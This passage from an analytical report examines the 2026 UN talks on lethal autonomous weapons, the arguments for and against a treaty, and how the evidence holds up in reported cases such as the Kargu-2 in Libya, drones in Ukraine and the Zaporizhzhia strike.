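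Russia was not the only obstacle. Two EU diplomats said that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. Even if Russia had accepted the word "negotiate", the legal force of the result would probably have remained undecided, because the 2:00 draft had left it open.

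Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass could be half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said states would now start drafting. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that they would have to work out which weapons the laws of war might prohibit and which need regulation instead.

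The new mandate is a small step forward because it covers the instrument itself, while the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of one. But the experts must still agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028, as they could in 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", which is fair if the comparison is with Schialer's plan.

### Why the major powers refused

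The United States and Russia both hold that the existing laws of war are enough. Those laws apply to all weapons, and states that have joined the 1977 protocol must review new weapons for compliance. The United States has argued for years, much as Arkin does, that autonomy could make attacks more precise and save civilians, and that voluntary guidelines would spread good practice while keeping this benefit. Russia told the experts in 2017 that the lack of working examples made the discussion difficult, and that civilian and military autonomy were hard to separate.

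Both countries also have an obvious interest in the matter. ABC News described them as wanting a freer hand to develop such weapons, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. That interest makes it unlikely that better arguments alone would have changed either government's vote, though it doesn't make their own arguments wrong.

Supporters of a treaty answer that general principles leave too much to each army's interpretation. Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It would restrict the rest by limiting their targets, area and duration of use, and by requiring human supervision. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, gave another reason: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty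 Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned just before the conference that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

The claim that existing law suffices fits Sharkey's early position better than his later one. If robots cannot obey the laws of war, using them among civilians is already unlawful, and a treaty would only make the prohibition clearer and easier to enforce. His later moral objection has no clear basis in existing law, so binding armies to it would require a new rule.

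### Would a ban work?

In 2009, the year ICRAC was founded, an article in *Contemporary Security Policy* argued for limits on particular offensive weapons rather than a general ban. The parties to the CCW had already taken this approach in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. That protocol is good evidence that states can prohibit a weapon in advance. But a blinding laser is a fairly distinct device that few armies thought they needed, whereas autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon.

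The law professors Anderson and Waxman opposed a ban. One of their central arguments was that armies automate one function at a time, so there may be no clear moment when a weapon becomes subject to the ban. They also expected the least scrupulous states to ignore a ban, and thought it could deny civilians the protection of more precise weapons. They preferred shared standards that would develop gradually alongside the technology.

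Compliance is also hard to check, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update may turn one into the other. In 2013, Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed for ICRAC that each weapon keep a sealed record showing that a person had ordered the attack. A cryptographic code would prevent anyone from altering the record unnoticed, and inspectors could later examine the records of suspicious strikes. This could work for states that want to prove their good behaviour, but it would do little about a state that refuses inspections or builds weapons in secret.

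Some of these objections are weaker now because the treaty under discussion is no longer a general ban. A mix of prohibitions and restrictions, like the one the Red Cross wants, is already fairly close to limits on particular weapons. It could allow ship defences and similar systems while forbidding machines that hunt people. Negotiators would still have to draw the line, but they could do so by type of target or by area, which is easier than defining autonomy in general.

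The other reply is political. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, argues that disarmament has succeeded "even during times of deep geopolitical adversity". He urges states to leave the CCW for a forum where a majority can decide. Past treaties partly support him. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union then violated it with a vast secret programme. Supporters of a landmine ban left the CCW and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 five European states near Russia decided to withdraw.

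A treaty outside the CCW could therefore have strict terms and bind well over a hundred states, while the countries with the most advanced weapons stayed out. Campaigners hope it would still put pressure on those countries, as the landmine ban did for many years when the United States mostly stopped using and exporting mines. Drones that choose their own targets may be harder to stigmatise than mines, because armies at war see them as a way to overcome jamming and shortages of soldiers. After Geneva, states that want rules can choose between a forum where each of the main military powers can block a treaty and one that can adopt a treaty those powers will probably not sign.

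## Which weapons that choose their own targets have been used since?

Armies already had weapons that choose their own targets when Sharkey gave his warnings, but used them mainly against radars and incoming missiles. Since then there have been three prominent reports of drones picking out targets on the ground while out of contact with an operator, one in Libya in 2020 and two in Ukraine, in 2024 and 2026. None is fully proven. The best documented case is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, but a person had already chosen the petrol station that the drone flew towards.

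### Radar hunters and border guns

In the 1980s, Israel developed the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition that Sharkey discussed in 2012. Its crew launches it from the ground into an area where they expect air-defence radars. It can circle there for up to nine hours, and it needs this long because troops often switch their radars off to hide them. People choose the area, the launch time and the kind of signal to target, but the Harpy selects which radar to hit and when to dive, without human approval. The manufacturer calls it an autonomous weapon, according to a Verge article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

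The way the Harpy works is well documented, but there is much less evidence of what it has hit. Most combat reports, such as those from the fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenia, concern a later model, the Harop, whose operator can watch the target through a camera and call off the attack. The Harpy also caused little alarm because its possible mistakes are limited. It targets radars, so it may dive on one in the wrong place, but it won't mistake a child for a soldier.

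The sentry robots of South Korea and Israel were a more worrying precedent, because they aim at people. In 2010, South Korea tried out the SGR-A1, a machine gun with heat and motion sensors, on its border with the North. The sensors find an intruder and alert a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. Accounts differ on whether the gun can also fire by itself, and there is no public record of it shooting anyone. The South Korean firm DoDAAM, which makes a different sentry gun, told the BBC in 2015 that its first turret could fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards. Operators therefore had to enter a password and give the order to fire.

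The sentry guns with the clearest record of killing are human-in-the-loop weapons. Israel began installing remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza fence at about the time of Sharkey's warnings. Soldiers in a control room watch the camera images and fire the guns, and they have killed people this way.

### The fate of the American plans

The Pentagon ended the Future Combat Systems programme in June 2009, about six months after Sharkey's article in *Science*, having spent roughly $18 billion on it. Defense Secretary Robert Gates objected that the vehicle designs did not reflect what the Army had learned about roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army continued one armed robot from the programme as a separate project and cancelled it in 2011.

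The Army also missed Congress's goal of making a third of its fighting vehicles unmanned by 2015. By then it owned thousands of small robots for bomb disposal and reconnaissance, but had no unmanned fighting vehicle in regular service. This was mostly because of cost and poor design. Qualms about letting machines kill played little part, so the failure is weak evidence that armies didn't want autonomy.

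Ground robots with machine guns eventually entered combat in some numbers in Ukraine. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) describes turrets that Ukrainian units have fielded since 2024. The operator controls the gun with a tablet and may be in a dugout hundreds of metres away. These machines do the job the Army had planned for SWORDS, and as with SWORDS, a person does the shooting.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

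The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives on its target. An operator can steer it, or it can steer itself using image recognition. In spring 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, drove commander Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described the pursuit, and several publications reported that autonomous robots might have hunted people for the first time.

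The claim rests on two sentences. In the first, the panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems" like the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions. Because of the "or", it is unclear which kind of aircraft attacked whom, and "remotely engaged" describes an attack by a distant operator at least as well as one by a machine acting alone. In the second, the panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, but they may still have been connected to one.

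The panel wrote that the weapons had been programmed to attack autonomously, which goes further than saying that the Kargu-2 could do so. It did not write that any particular attack took place without an operator, or that such an attack killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) interprets the passage the same way.

Some of the coverage also misread the panel's report. The Verge, in an otherwise careful article, reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. The panel used those words about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which are vehicles armed with guns and missiles.

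The panel published little evidence on how the Kargu-2 was used, and its annex on the weapon is a single infographic. The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so it mainly had to show that Turkey had delivered the drone. The jamming described in this passage was directed against Haftar's aircraft, so the text gives no reason why the Kargu-2's operators would have lost contact with the drone.

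Turkish officials denied the story. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's arms procurement agency, said the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said an operator has to press a button, EurAsian Times reported. Both men had an interest in denying the story, and STM had advertised software that could respond to targets including a "person".

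Two specialists interviewed by The Verge disagreed about the passage. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London said "we don't necessarily know", and pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the battle. McDonald's view is better supported. There is good evidence that a drone capable of autonomous attack was present in the Libyan war, but the evidence that it attacked anyone autonomously is weak. More wreckage might not settle the question because, as Kallenborn noted, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously.

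### How a drone finishes an attack after losing its link

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot flies by video. The radio link often fails just before impact, because jammers near the target drown out the signal and a low-flying drone drops out of the pilot's line of sight. Terminal guidance covers this last stretch:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy by video and finds a target, such as a truck.
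2. While the link still works, the pilot marks the truck on the screen.
3. A computer on the drone stores what that patch of the image looks like and looks for the best match in each new frame.
4. The software steers so that the patch stays in the centre of the picture. If the link drops, the drone flies on and hits the truck.

A person chooses the particular truck to attack and sees it seconds beforehand, so the computer does not have to identify it as a truck. The attack can still go wrong, for instance if smoke hides the truck or the software switches to a similar object beside it, and nobody can call the drone off once the link is lost.

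A drone that searches for its own target gets only an area and a list of object types from its operator. Its software compares the camera images with examples from its training and scores each possible match. It attacks if a score is high enough, choosing one target if there are several candidates. It may attack an object that no person has ever seen. An error in the search can make the drone hit the wrong object accurately, whereas an error in terminal guidance usually makes it miss.

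Figures are available for terminal guidance and related aids, but there are no comparable ones for drones that search for targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is a rough estimate from the field rather than a controlled comparison, and units may well have used the better drones on easier targets. The company Auterion agreed in 2025 to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, but the number of kits ordered is a poor guide to how many attacks used them.

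Armies can keep a human choosing the target despite jamming. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which jammers can't affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag, and each drone still needs a pilot. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will lead armies to stop having people choose targets altogether.

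### Reports of attacks without an operator in Ukraine

In June 2026 New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a test from two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten drones towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar. People chose the area and launched the drones, which then entered "Terminator mode", cut their communication links, searched the area and attacked what they found. They reportedly killed a couple of soldiers and also targeted a tank.

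If this happened as described, it is the clearest case of what Sharkey feared, but it is also the worst documented of the three. The only source is the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial reason to make the technology sound effective, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account. The drones sent back no video, so somebody must have established the deaths in another way, perhaps by watching from a second drone. Another Ukrainian company, Saker, told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had made a few strikes without an operator, but there is no public proof of this either.

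The Zaporizhzhia case has physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, about six Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the city, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the attack. According to Ukrainian officials and experts, a person programmed the drone to fly to the station, and it stayed on course by comparing its surroundings with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, it searched for a type of object that its software was trained to recognise, apparently propane tanks.

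The investigators found cameras but no antennas in the wreckage of such drones, and the group that attacked on 6 July sent out no radio signals. Each of the two wrecks that reporters saw contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia recognised it from photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The computer's data were not encrypted, so the experts could read the list of objects the drone was meant to attack.

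Without an antenna, nobody could have steered the drone or called it off after launch, so the human was out of the loop. But the missing antenna doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because an aircraft without a radio can also fly to fixed coordinates. The computer doesn't prove it either, since the same model could run terminal guidance. The claim that the drone chose depends mainly on the list of objects in the code, which Ukrainian experts have described but outsiders can't check. Also, neither of the two wrecks was the drone that killed the three people. The Ukrainian account is probably right, but it comes from one side in the war.

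The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people had decided to attack gas cylinders and picked the station. He compares the drone with the Harpy, with an American anti-ship missile that selects the most valuable vessel in a group, and with the Ukrainian drones that use terminal guidance to chase a target after losing their link. The last comparison goes too far, because the pilot of a Ukrainian drone has seen the specific object it will hit. The American BLU-108 is a closer match, since it also looks for a type of object inside a small area that people have chosen.

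The deaths are also not a very good illustration of Sharkey's argument about telling civilians from combatants. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of the tanks, so the immediate cause was poor flying. People had decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and hitting the tanks as planned would still have endangered everyone there.

Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. Officially, Ukraine fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that its forces are testing such systems in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

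An Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 21 November 2026 reported that there has been no widespread rollout of drones able to strike independently. Activists say such drones "have already been deployed in some select instances", though deployment is not the same as a confirmed strike. *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report in Gulf News, also says the weapons are not yet in widespread use. It adds that analysts have noted their use in American attacks on Iran, but it names no weapon or incident, so the claim is hard to assess.

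### Systems that recommend targets

News reports often confuse these weapons with software that recommends targets to people. Such software compiles a list of targets from satellite pictures, intercepted calls and other data. A person then approves each target, and an ordinary aircraft or missile attacks it. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on each. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts check every target.

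In the war against Iran in 2026, American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day, according to Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He cites this as an example of AI's growing role in finding targets, and complains that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons barely address it. His complaint is fair, because AI targeting systems have probably influenced far more strikes than all the autonomous drones in Ukraine. Sharkey, too, dismissed approval within seconds as a form of human control in 2018. But someone still approves each strike and could refuse, so counting these systems as autonomous weapons would make Sharkey's forecast look more accurate than it was.

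### Armed groups and cheap drones

Armed groups did take up cheap drones, though several years later than Sharkey expected. The Islamic State was the first to use them on a large scale. In October 2016, two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq were examining one of its drones when a hidden charge exploded and killed them. During the battle for Mosul in the following months, its members dropped grenades from shop-bought, remote-controlled quadcopters. They also kept using suicide bombers, sending hundreds in cars against the Iraqi army and using drones to guide some of them through the streets and film the explosions.

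In January 2018 thirteen home-made aircraft attacked two Russian bases in Syria. According to the Russian defence ministry, they flew to their targets by satellite navigation. They closely resembled the £250 aeroplane that Sharkey had described ten years earlier and that The Register had mocked. People had entered the coordinates in advance, so the aircraft were not autonomous weapons. The same is true of most of the long-range drones that the Houthi movement in Yemen has launched at Saudi Arabia and Israel.

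On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small piloted drones to drop explosives on Israel's cameras, communications towers and remote-controlled sentry guns along the Gaza fence. The strikes put the guns out of action and opened the way for attackers on foot.

There is no well-documented case of an armed group using a drone that chose its own target. Hardware prices are no longer much of an obstacle, since the Jetson Orin computer is widely available from resellers. But a group would still have to train the software on pictures of its targets and make it work on a small aircraft in flight, and piloted drones already do most of what these groups want.
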